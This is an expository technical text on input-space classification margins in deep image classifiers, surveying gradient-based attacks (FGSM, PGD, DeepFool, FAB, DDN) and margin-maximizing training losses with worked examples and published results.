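# Training deep networks to maximize input-space classification margins

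## What an input-space margin is and why it is hard to compute

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Deep neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but a deliberate change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. The input-space margin of a picture is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get it wrong, so a network with large margins is hard to fool. Several groups have tried to train networks for large margins, mostly on two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks). They all face the problem that nobody can compute the margin exactly for a deep network of ordinary size.

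### Logits, boundary and margin

For an input $x$, a network with $K$ classes produces $K$ scores $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, the logits. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. Write $y$ for the true class. The decision boundary is then the set of inputs at which $f_y$ ties with the largest of the other logits, and the margin is the distance from $x$ to that set:

$$d(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_y(x+\delta).$$

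*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition and calls the minimizing $\delta$ the "shortest successful perturbation". An input the network already misclassifies has margin zero, because $\delta=0$ satisfies the constraint. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) follows an older usage in which "the margin" is the smallest such distance over a whole training set. Under the per-example definition, each input has its own margin, and a dataset has a distribution of margins.

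Measuring distance requires a norm, and two are in common use. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. The two norms can give very different lengths for the same change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values (three colours at 1,024 positions). On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 has l-infinity length 0.03 and l2 length 1.74, while changing one value from 0 to 1 has length 1 in both norms.

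If a picture has margin $r$, no perturbation shorter than $r$ changes its label, because the margin is defined as the length of the shortest perturbation that does. This holds for every direction in input space, including those no attacker has tried.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier the margin has a formula. Take two classes and a single score $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$ whose sign decides the label. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $w\cdot\delta$, and to reach the boundary this shift has to cancel $g(x)$. Hölder's inequality caps the shift at $\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, where the q-norm is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation (l2 pairs with itself, l-infinity with l1). Some perturbation attains the cap, so the distance is

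$$d(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

With $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $x=(2,1)$, the score is 10. The l2 margin is 10/5 = 2, and the shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to $w$. The l-infinity margin is 10/7, about 1.43, and the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary lowers both coordinates by that amount.

The l1 norm in the denominator can make margins small in high dimensions, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, changing each input by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon mn$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the l-infinity length of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$. Small margins therefore occur in linear models as well as deep networks. The paper's logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with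 1.6% error, but the error rose to 99% when every pixel was moved by 0.25 in the worst direction.

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose boundary separates the training data with the largest possible l2 distance to the nearest example. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can scale them so that the nearest example has a score of absolute value 1. Its distance to the boundary is then $1/\|w\|_2$. Maximizing this distance is equivalent to minimizing $\|w\|_2^2$ subject to $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1$ for every example, with labels $y_i=\pm1$. This problem is convex, and standard solvers find its global optimum.

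### What goes wrong in a deep network

None of this carries over directly to a deep network, which has no single weight vector $w$. The gradient of its logits changes with the input, and the boundary bends. The usual building block is the ReLU, a unit that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear, and it is easy to find the nearest boundary point with that pattern of activity. But there can be far too many patterns to check. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the naive exact method as case-splitting, which solves a linear sub-problem for each pattern. With 300 units, there are up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

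Smarter search helps somewhat. The Reluplex algorithm first sets the ReLU constraints aside and solves the remaining linear problem, then splits into cases only for units whose state isn't settled by the bounds it has derived. But *Reluplex* (2017) also proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in the worst case. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Reluplex can take several hours to find the margin of one example on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Mixed-integer programming, the main exact alternative, can handle medium-sized networks, but it is much slower on ordinarily trained networks than on those trained to be easy to verify. Networks with smooth activation functions aren't even piecewise linear, and *Compositional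 Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls computing the exact distance for them "effectively intractable".

The input-space margin is easily confused with the logit margin, which is trivial to compute in any network. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the other logits; *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) defines both margins. If the true class has logit 5 and the other classes have 3 and 1, the logit margin is 2. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer changes the logits to 10, 6 and 2, and the logit margin to 4. But the logits still tie at the same inputs as before, so the decision boundary and the input-space margin don't change. The probability that the network assigns to the true class rises from 87% to 98%, and the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of that probability, which ordinary training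 minimizes) falls from 0.14 to 0.02. Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially without moving the boundary away from any input.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Since the exact margin is too hard to compute, people bound it from above and below. A successful attack finds a perturbation of some length $s$ that changes the label, so the margin is at most $s$. A proof that no perturbation shorter than $r$ can change the label shows that the margin is at least $r$. A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded.

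The simplest proofs use a Lipschitz constant, a number $C$ such that the vector of logits never moves more than $C$ times as far as the input does. A perturbation can lower the true logit and raise a rival's at the same time, which costs a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the result that Luo gives is a safe l2 radius of

$$\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,C}.$$

With a logit margin of 2 and $C=10$, the radius is 0.14. Doubling the logits doubles both the numerator and $C$, so the radius stays the same. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the smallest valid $C$ is NP-hard to compute for a range of norms, even for two-layer ReLU networks. In practice, people use a larger $C$, which gives a radius that is still valid but smaller than the true margin. Some training methods aim to increase these certified margins.

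On the attack side the basic tool is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It applies the best l-infinity move against a linear model to the gradient of the network's loss $L$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attack needs only one gradient computation. On MNIST with $\epsilon=0.25$, it made a small nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

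Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget, moves a short distance $\alpha$ in the sign direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and clips the result back whenever it strays outside:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ does the clipping. Neither attack looks for the shortest successful perturbation. They ask only whether one exists within $\epsilon$, and a success puts the margin at or below $\epsilon$ without locating it more closely.

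### Adversarial training with one shared budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned PGD into the standard defence. They wrote robust training as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Each training step uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum for every example in the batch, then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed examples. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies this update because the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The justification in practice is that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

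Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD solves the inner problem by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

The usual score for such a network is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of examples that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget, which is the share whose margin exceeds $\epsilon$. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so published figures give the accuracy under a particular attack, today mostly AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. These figures can only overestimate robust accuracy, by an amount that depends on the attack. For example, the CIFAR-10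 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty, all with the same weights and the same budget. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but *RobustBench* leaves them out because the bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks whose training did not include the certification.

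The min-max objective uses the same perturbation budget $\epsilon$ for all examples, which Ding and colleagues object to. A budget that is too small leaves the network fragile, and one that is too large reduces accuracy. Some pictures are more ambiguous than others, so no single value is likely to suit them all.

### Why 8/255

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues used this precision to justify the l-infinity norm, arguing that a sensible classifier should not change its answer if no pixel changes by more than the storage format can record. A budget of 8/255 is much larger than this argument supports, since it lets every value change by eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested with this budget on CIFAR-10. Croce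 and colleagues later adopted it for their public leaderboard, along with 0.5 for l2, as thresholds from the literature at which the true label "should stay the same". For MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, Mądry and colleagues used an l-infinity budget of 0.3.

Being able to compare results is now reason enough to keep using 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255, compared with 20 for l2. The 98 models have a mean accuracy of 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under attack. As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench has 73.7% robust accuracy.

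*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the 8/255 budget as unrealistically strong because even simple detectors spot perturbations of this size almost every time. That matters for security in practice but doesn't affect where the boundary lies. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raise a more serious problem in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had perturbed within the budget, and estimated from this small study that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. On those images, a classifier that saw exactly as people do would have a margin below 8/255, and a network that kept the original label would be wrong.

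## Estimating the distance to the boundary with one linear step or many

The margin of a linear classifier has a formula, and a deep network is nearly linear in a small enough neighbourhood of most inputs. The fastest way to estimate a network's margin is therefore to apply this formula to the network's linear approximation at $x$. Elsayed and colleagues built a training loss on this estimate, and Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, used it to measure the margins of trained networks. Several attacks repeat this step, linearizing the network again at each new point, to search for the nearest boundary point. Repeating the step takes more computation and corrects only some of the estimate's errors.

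### The linearized distance

Take the true class $y$ and one rival class $j$. The distance from $x$ to the inputs where their logits tie is

$$d_j(x)=\min_\delta\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_y(x+\delta)=f_j(x+\delta).$$

The constraint makes this hard, because the logits of a deep network are complicated functions of $\delta$. Replacing each logit with its first-order expansion, $f_i(x+\delta)\approx f_i(x)+\nabla_x f_i(x)\cdot\delta$, turns the constraint into a single linear equation, $g\cdot\delta=-\Delta$. Here $\Delta=f_y(x)-f_j(x)$ is the logit difference and $g=\nabla_x f_y(x)-\nabla_x f_j(x)$ is the gradient difference.

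This is the linear classifier's problem again, with $g$ as the weight vector and $\Delta$ as the score, so the shortest solution has length $|\Delta|/\|g\|_q$. Written out in full, the linearized distance is

$$\tilde d_j(x)=\frac{|f_y(x)-f_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f_y(x)-\nabla_x f_j(x)\|_q}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 2 and the gradient difference is $(3,4)$. In l2 the estimate is $2/5=0.4$, and the perturbation that attains it is $(-0.24,-0.32)$, which points opposite the gradient difference. In l-infinity the dual norm is l1, so the estimate is $2/7$, about 0.29, and both coordinates fall by that amount. In l1, which measures a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes, the dual norm is l-infinity, so the estimate is $2/4=0.5$. Only the second coordinate changes, because the gradient difference is larger there.

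With more than two classes, the estimated margin is the smallest $\tilde d_j$ over all rival classes. The nearest rival isn't always the class with the second-highest logit. A rival whose logit trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 5 is 0.4 away, while one that trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 10 is 0.3 away. Checking every rival requires the gradients of all $K$ logits. Jiang and colleagues avoid most of that computation by comparing the true class with the runner-up alone.

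Doubling every logit leaves the estimate unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator double together.

For a ReLU network, the expansion is exact within the region of input space where the same units stay active. If the perturbation ends inside that region, it ends at a real tie between the two logits, so the margin is at most $\tilde d_j$. The margin may be smaller, since the boundary can come closer in a region that the straight path never enters. If the perturbation leaves the region, the estimate has no guaranteed relation to the margin.

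### Errors in both directions

The estimate can be too large or too small, even in one dimension. Let $\varphi(t)$ be the logit margin at position $t$ on a line. The boundary lies where $\varphi(t)=0$, and the estimated distance to it is $\varphi/|\varphi'|$.

If the logit margin along a line is $\varphi(t)=1-t^2$, then at $t=0.1$ the margin is 0.99 and the slope is $-0.2$, so one linear step gives an estimated distance to the boundary of $0.99/0.2=4.95$. The true distance is only 0.9, because the boundary is at $t=1$. The estimate is too large because the function is nearly flat at $t=0.1$ and steepens afterwards, so it reaches zero long before its tangent does.

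For $\varphi(t)=e^{-t}-e^{-2}$ at $t=0$, the logit margin is about 0.86 and the slope is $-1$, so the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is about 0.86. The true distance is 2, because the function flattens on the way to the boundary and the tangent line reaches zero before the function does.

In a training loss, overestimating the distance is more dangerous than underestimating it. A simple margin loss with target $\gamma$ penalizes each example by $\max(0,\gamma-\tilde d)$, where $\tilde d$ is the estimated distance. With $\gamma=2$, the first input incurs no penalty and contributes no gradient, although a perturbation of length 0.9 fools the classifier. The second input incurs a penalty of 1.14 even though its margin already meets the target. This unnecessary penalty wastes training effort and may reduce accuracy, but it doesn't leave the input vulnerable to small perturbations.

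Training can also cause overestimates by shrinking the denominator of the ratio. If the network changes from $1-t^2$ to $1-t^4$, the boundary stays at $t=1$, but at $t=0.1$ the slope falls to $-0.004$ and the estimate jumps from 4.95 to 250. The loss would reward this increase even though the margin is still 0.9. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist, and an optimizer can cause it directly when the loss is built on the gradient at $x$.

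### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the linear step into a search. At the current point $x_i$, the algorithm computes the linearized distance to every rival and takes the shortest step to the closest of these approximate boundaries. In l2 the step is

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\frac{\Delta_i}{\|g_i\|_2^2}\,g_i,$$

with $\Delta_i$ and $g_i$ computed at $x_i$. It then linearizes again at the new point and stops as soon as the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Because the points can settle on the boundary without crossing it, the algorithm lengthens the final perturbation by 2%. With two classes the procedure amounts to Newton's method for finding a root.

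Repeating the step corrects the underestimate in the second example, where the successive points 0.86, 1.54, 1.91 and 1.996 approach the boundary at 2. It doesn't help in the first example, because the first step lands at $t=5.05$, where the label has already changed. The search stops there and returns 4.95 (plus the 2%) for a margin of 0.9. Further linearizations from that point would have landed at 2.62, 1.50 and 1.08, so the stopping rule causes the overestimate.

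DeepFool is fast, usually needing fewer than three iterations according to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. On the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, it took 1.1 seconds for one image on a 2015 laptop, while an older method that solves a series of optimization problems took more than 50 seconds. DeepFool's perturbations were also slightly shorter. The researchers acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and may not converge to the shortest perturbation, though they believed its results were good approximations. The low iteration count doesn't prove this, since a search that overshoots on its first step also finishes quickly.

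*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) checks DeepFool's output against two properties that a shortest l2 perturbation must have. Scaling the perturbation by any factor below 1 should restore the original label, and the perturbation should meet the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations can end well past the boundary, and their direction often differs from the perpendicular at the end point. The direction can differ because each step starts from the latest point and is perpendicular to a different approximate boundary, so the total perturbation from the original image need not be perpendicular to the actual boundary.

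### FAB

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, addressed both problems. Their attack, FAB, linearizes at the current point $x^{(i)}$ and picks the nearest approximate boundary, as DeepFool does. It then projects two points onto that boundary, the current one and the original picture $x$, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections:

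$$x^{(i+1)}=(1-\alpha)\,\text{proj}(x^{(i)})+\alpha\,\text{proj}(x).$$

For example, suppose the original image is $(0,0)$, the current point is $(1,0)$, and the linearized boundary is the line $z_1+z_2=2$. The current point projects to $(1.5,0.5)$, which is where DeepFool would move and is 1.58 from the original image. The original image projects to $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 away. Averaging the two projections, with weight $\alpha=0.1$ on the second, gives $(1.45,0.55)$. This point is also on the line, and at a distance of 1.55 it is slightly closer to the original image than DeepFool's point.

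Going straight to $(1,1)$ would be shorter still, but the linearization is taken at $(1,0)$ and becomes less reliable farther from that point. FAB therefore sets $\alpha$, the weight on the original picture, from the distances of the current point and the original to the approximate boundary. This weight is small when the current point is close to the boundary, and it never exceeds 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. FAB's projections also respect the permitted range of pixel values, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. A slight extrapolation, 5% on these datasets, helps the search cross the boundary.

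FAB also continues after it finds a misclassified point. Each time it reaches one, it records the distance from the original picture, moves 10% of the way back and linearizes again. At the end it takes three interpolation steps along the line between the original and the best adversarial example, which removes most of the remaining overshoot. It can then restart from a random point at half the best distance found. Croce and Hein removed these parts one at a time on an adversarially trained MNIST network and found that each contributed to the improvement over DeepFool.

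Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus projections that take little compute by comparison. However, the backward pass has to compute the gradients of all $K$ logits. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, count this as $K$ backward passes, which they consider prohibitive for training. A targeted version, which AutoAttack uses, fixes a single rival class and needs only one gradient per step.

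FAB is more practical than PGD for measuring margins because it returns a distance for each image. One run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas PGD must be rerun for each budget. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 restarts, FAB took 12,093 seconds, and PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets.

### DDN

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) reaches the boundary without a linear model of it. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN as a less computationally intensive alternative to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimizes the squared length of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for failing to change the label. The best weight ranges from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across MNIST images, so the Carlini-Wagner attack has to search for it for each image.

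DDN avoids the weight by treating the perturbation's length as a separate variable. Each iteration steps a set length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If the network still classifies the current image correctly, the algorithm increases the permitted length by 5%; otherwise, it reduces it by 5%. It then rescales the perturbation to that length and clips the pixels to their valid range. Near the boundary, the image alternates between the two sides, and each increase followed by a decrease multiplies the length by $1.05\times0.95=0.9975$, so the length slowly shrinks. The algorithm returns the shortest perturbation it found that changed the label.

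DDN computes one gradient per iteration, whatever the number of classes. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 iterations took 4.7 seconds and found perturbations with a mean length of 0.150. The Carlini-Wagner attack used about 36,000 gradients and took 1,793 seconds to reach 0.154. On MNIST, DDN's perturbations were slightly longer, with a mean of 1.46 after 100 iterations and 1.42 after 1,000, compared with 1.40 for Carlini-Wagner. DDN was fast enough for Rony and colleagues to run 100 iterations at every training step. Ding and colleagues based their margin training on a different search, derived from PGD.

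### Why a search may return only a locally nearest point

All these searches follow gradients, and a gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed. Suppose the logit margin along a line is $\varphi(t)=(3+2t-t^2)\,e^{-t}$. It is zero at $t=-1$ and $t=3$, so an input at $t=0$ has an input-space margin of 1. At that input the logit margin is 3 and its slope is $-1$, so the linear step moves right by 3 and lands on the boundary at $t=3$. The estimate is three times too large, but the error can't be detected from the end point, because the logits tie there and no other boundary point near $t=3$ is closer to the input.

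FAB's steps back towards the input keep returning to the same boundary point, but a random restart can find a different one. FAB would restart at half the distance found, at $t=1.5$ or $t=-1.5$, and from $-1.5$ the next linearizations lead to the true nearest point at $-1$. This takes a couple of tries in one dimension, but with 3,072 pixel values there are far more directions than restarts can cover. Xu and colleagues accept a locally nearest point as the best a search can be expected to find, because the problem isn't convex.

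They also tested whether the boundary points FAB found were at least locally the nearest. In l2, they required the logit margin at the point to be within 0.1 of zero and the cosine between the gradient there and the direction back to the image to exceed 0.8. FAB's points met both conditions for over 90% of correctly classified images.

The l-infinity test is stricter because it applies to individual pixel values. Any value that has moved less than the maximum can move further without increasing the l-infinity distance, so at a nearest point the logit margin should be insensitive to that value. After 100 iterations, about 85% of the points passed a relaxed version of the test. After 20 iterations, hardly any met the requirement on values that had moved less than the maximum. Searches short enough to use in training therefore tend to stop before they reach even a local optimum in l-infinity.

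### How far the estimates differ on trained networks

Unlike a successful attack, the one-step formula doesn't give an upper bound on the margin, because nobody evaluates the network at the end of the step. Direct comparisons between the formula and an iterated search on the same trained networks are hard to find. The closest substitute is DeepFool, whose first step has the linearized distance as its length. Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool and the two stronger attacks on six networks and recorded the median l2 length of the perturbations.

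| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | DDN, 1,000 iterations | Shortest of the three per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 2.29 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 5.29 | 2.11 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 4.18 | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
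| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 1.12 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

DeepFool's median perturbation length is between 1.4 and 3.5 times the shortest length found. Part of the gap on MNIST arises because DeepFool found no adversarial example for about a quarter of the images on the standard network, and the median counts each failure as the distance to a plain grey image. On CIFAR-10 it nearly always found one, so the gap there comes mostly from perturbations that are too long. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the standard CIFAR-10 network appears to have 38.3% robust accuracy under DeepFool, but the three attacks together reduce it to 0.1%.

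Rony and colleagues remark that DeepFool seems to do worse against adversarially trained networks. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fits this pattern, but the largest ratio in the table belongs to a standard network. Architecture also seems to matter. On a smaller standard CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median was only about 14% above DDN's, and on a standard ImageNet network it was lower than DDN's (0.27 compared with 0.32).

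Croce and Hein found a similar spread. Across 30 combinations of network and l2 budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10, robust accuracy averaged 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, robust accuracy under DeepFool was 91.4 percentage points higher than under the best attack. FAB also sometimes did worse than the best attack, and in one l-infinity case robust accuracy under FAB was 17.1 points higher.

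A poor distance estimate can also give the wrong direction for a change in robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. According to DeepFool, the network became less robust in the first extra epoch. The FGSM measure did not show that drop and overstated the later gains.

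## Losses built on the linearized distance

The linearized distance is fast enough to compute at every training step and differentiable, so an optimizer can adjust the weights to increase it. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) built a loss that penalizes every training image whose estimated distance to the boundary is below a target. Matyasko and Chau pursued the same aim in *Margin Maximization for Robust Classification Using Deep Learning* (2017). Related methods penalize only the gradient in the denominator or replace the single linear step with a full DeepFool search.

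### The loss of Elsayed and colleagues

For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and a rival class $j$, the loss uses a signed linearized distance $s_j(x)$, which has $f_y(x)-f_j(x)$ in the numerator instead of its absolute value. It is positive when the true class has the higher logit and negative when the rival does. The penalty for this rival is $\max(0,\gamma-s_j(x))$, where $\gamma$ is the target distance, so it is zero once the signed distance reaches $\gamma$. This is the hinge loss of support vector machines with an estimated input-space distance in place of the score. With $\gamma=1$, a logit difference of 2 and a gradient norm of 5, the signed distance is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6.

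The sign matters for misclassified images. If the rival leads by 2 with the same gradient norm, the signed distance is $-0.4$ and the penalty is 1.4, so training moves the boundary past the image until the image is on the correct side at the target distance. An unsigned distance would give this image a penalty of 0.6, the same as a correctly classified image equally far from the boundary. Training could then reduce the penalty by moving the image deeper into the wrong class.

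The loss combines an image's penalties for each rival class by taking either their maximum or their sum. Suppose three rivals are at distances 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 and the target distance is 1. Their penalties are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the maximum is 0.6 and the sum is 0.9. The maximum depends only on the nearest rival, like the margin itself, while the sum pushes back every rival closer than the target. Both versions require a lot of computation on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Elsayed and colleagues used a single rival per image there, a heuristic that one reviewer of their paper questioned.

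The same formula works at a hidden layer. Let $h_\ell$ be the vector of values at layer $\ell$. Taking the gradients with respect to $h_\ell$ instead of $x$ gives an estimate of how far those values must move before the label changes, and the full loss adds up the penalties over the chosen layers, each with its own target $\gamma_\ell$:

$$\sum_{\ell}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ \max\!\left(0,\ \gamma_\ell-\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla_{h_\ell} f_y(x)-\nabla_{h_\ell} f_j(x)\|_q}\right).$$

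The other variant replaces the outer maximum with a sum. The estimate is exact at the last hidden layer because the logits are linear functions of that layer's values. For this reason, Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2020) work only at that layer in *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that in highly non-linear networks the input-space approximation quickly loses accuracy away from the boundary.

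However, distance at a hidden layer has no fixed scale. In a ReLU network, we can double all the values at one layer and halve the weights applied to them, which doubles the distance at that layer but leaves the classifier unchanged. Weinstein and colleagues correct for this by scaling with the largest feature norm in the batch. Input-space distance doesn't have this problem, because changing the weights doesn't rescale the pixels. A large hidden distance also doesn't imply a large input-space margin. If the network stretches small input changes tenfold before that layer, a hidden distance of 1 can correspond to an input-space margin of 0.1.

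Finally, Elsayed and colleagues added ordinary cross-entropy to the margin penalty and trained on a weighted sum of the two.

### Treating the gradient norm as a constant

The loss already contains a gradient with respect to the input, and training needs its derivative with respect to the weights. Write $\Delta$ for the logit difference and $g$ for the gradient difference. The derivative of the estimated distance has two parts:

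$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\Delta}{\|g\|_q}=\frac{1}{\|g\|_q}\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\Delta}{\|g\|_q^2}\,\frac{\partial \|g\|_q}{\partial\theta}.$$

The second part needs mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. These exist almost everywhere in a ReLU network, though a reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues wondered whether they exist. For example, if a small network computes $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ and its unit is active, the input gradient is $w_1w_2$, and its derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2$. Computing the mixed derivatives takes time and memory, especially when the loss covers many layers.

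Elsayed and colleagues therefore recomputed $\|g\|_q$ on every forward pass but treated it as a constant during backpropagation. With this shortcut, training took 20 to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

Holding the gradient norm fixed leaves an update that raises each image's logit difference with weight $1/\|g\|_q$. This update can push the parameters in directions that don't move the decision boundary. For example, an image with a logit difference of 2 and a gradient norm of 5 has an estimated distance of 0.4. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1.1 raises the difference to 2.2 and the norm to 5.5, so the distance stays at 0.4. With the norm held at 5, however, the predicted distance is 0.44, so the update keeps pushing the logits up. The update also has no term for lowering the gradient norm, which would increase the estimated distance too.

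That omission may help because it removes the direct incentive for gradient masking that the full derivative creates, although the network may still become flatter around the training images for other reasons.

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, measured the effect of omitting the derivative through the input gradient on a similar loss of their own. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST, five times for each setting. Test error was 1.79% with cross-entropy alone, 1.46% with their regularizer without this derivative, and 0.90% with the derivative included. Their reimplementation of the loss of Elsayed and colleagues did worse than 1.46%, though it also lacked other parts of Yan, Guo and Zhang's method. These are errors on unperturbed digits, so they show that omitting the derivative increases test error in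 this setting but don't measure its effect on the margin.

### What the experiments found

Elsayed and colleagues compared their loss with standard training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tested learning from wrong labels, learning from few examples, and resistance to adversarial perturbations.

In the label-noise experiments, networks were trained with a share of the labels corrupted and tested on clean ones. With 80% of the MNIST labels corrupted, the margin network reached 96.4% test accuracy, against 93.9% for cross-entropy. Accuracy can stay this high because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so the true label is still the most common one for each digit. The margin loss also improved accuracy when the training set was small.

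Yan and colleagues found similar benefits with their own implementation. They gave random labels to as many as 55,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. With 55,000 random labels, test error was above 40% with cross-entropy and below 10% with their regularizer. The loss of Elsayed and colleagues also did well, but consistently worse than the regularizer. With clean labels, training with the regularizer on only 20,000 images gave 1.54% error, slightly better than cross-entropy with all 60,000.

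Elsayed and colleagues tested adversarial robustness with FGSM and a version that repeats it in smaller steps. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1 and an attacker who has the network's own gradients, the margin network classified 44% of images correctly after single-step FGSM, compared with 33% for the cross-entropy network.

The 33% accuracy suggests that the attack is weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget is about 25/255, more than three times the usual 8/255, and FGSM's perturbation of a 224 by 224 image has l2 length 39. Rony and colleagues found that, for half the images, a perturbation of l2 length 0.32 or less is enough to make an ordinary ImageNet network misclassify them. If an ordinary network still classifies a third of its images correctly after a perturbation more than a hundred times as long, the attack is moving in a poor direction. The 11-point gain may therefore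 reflect larger margins, or only gradients that more often point a single-step attack in a poor direction.

The strongest attack Elsayed and colleagues ran was iterated FGSM. A reviewer pointed out at the time that they had left out the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is harder to defend against. Their experiments give much stronger evidence that the loss helps with bad labels and small datasets than they give for a claim about margins, and later tests with AutoAttack were unfavourable to it.

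### Targets that the distance cannot reach

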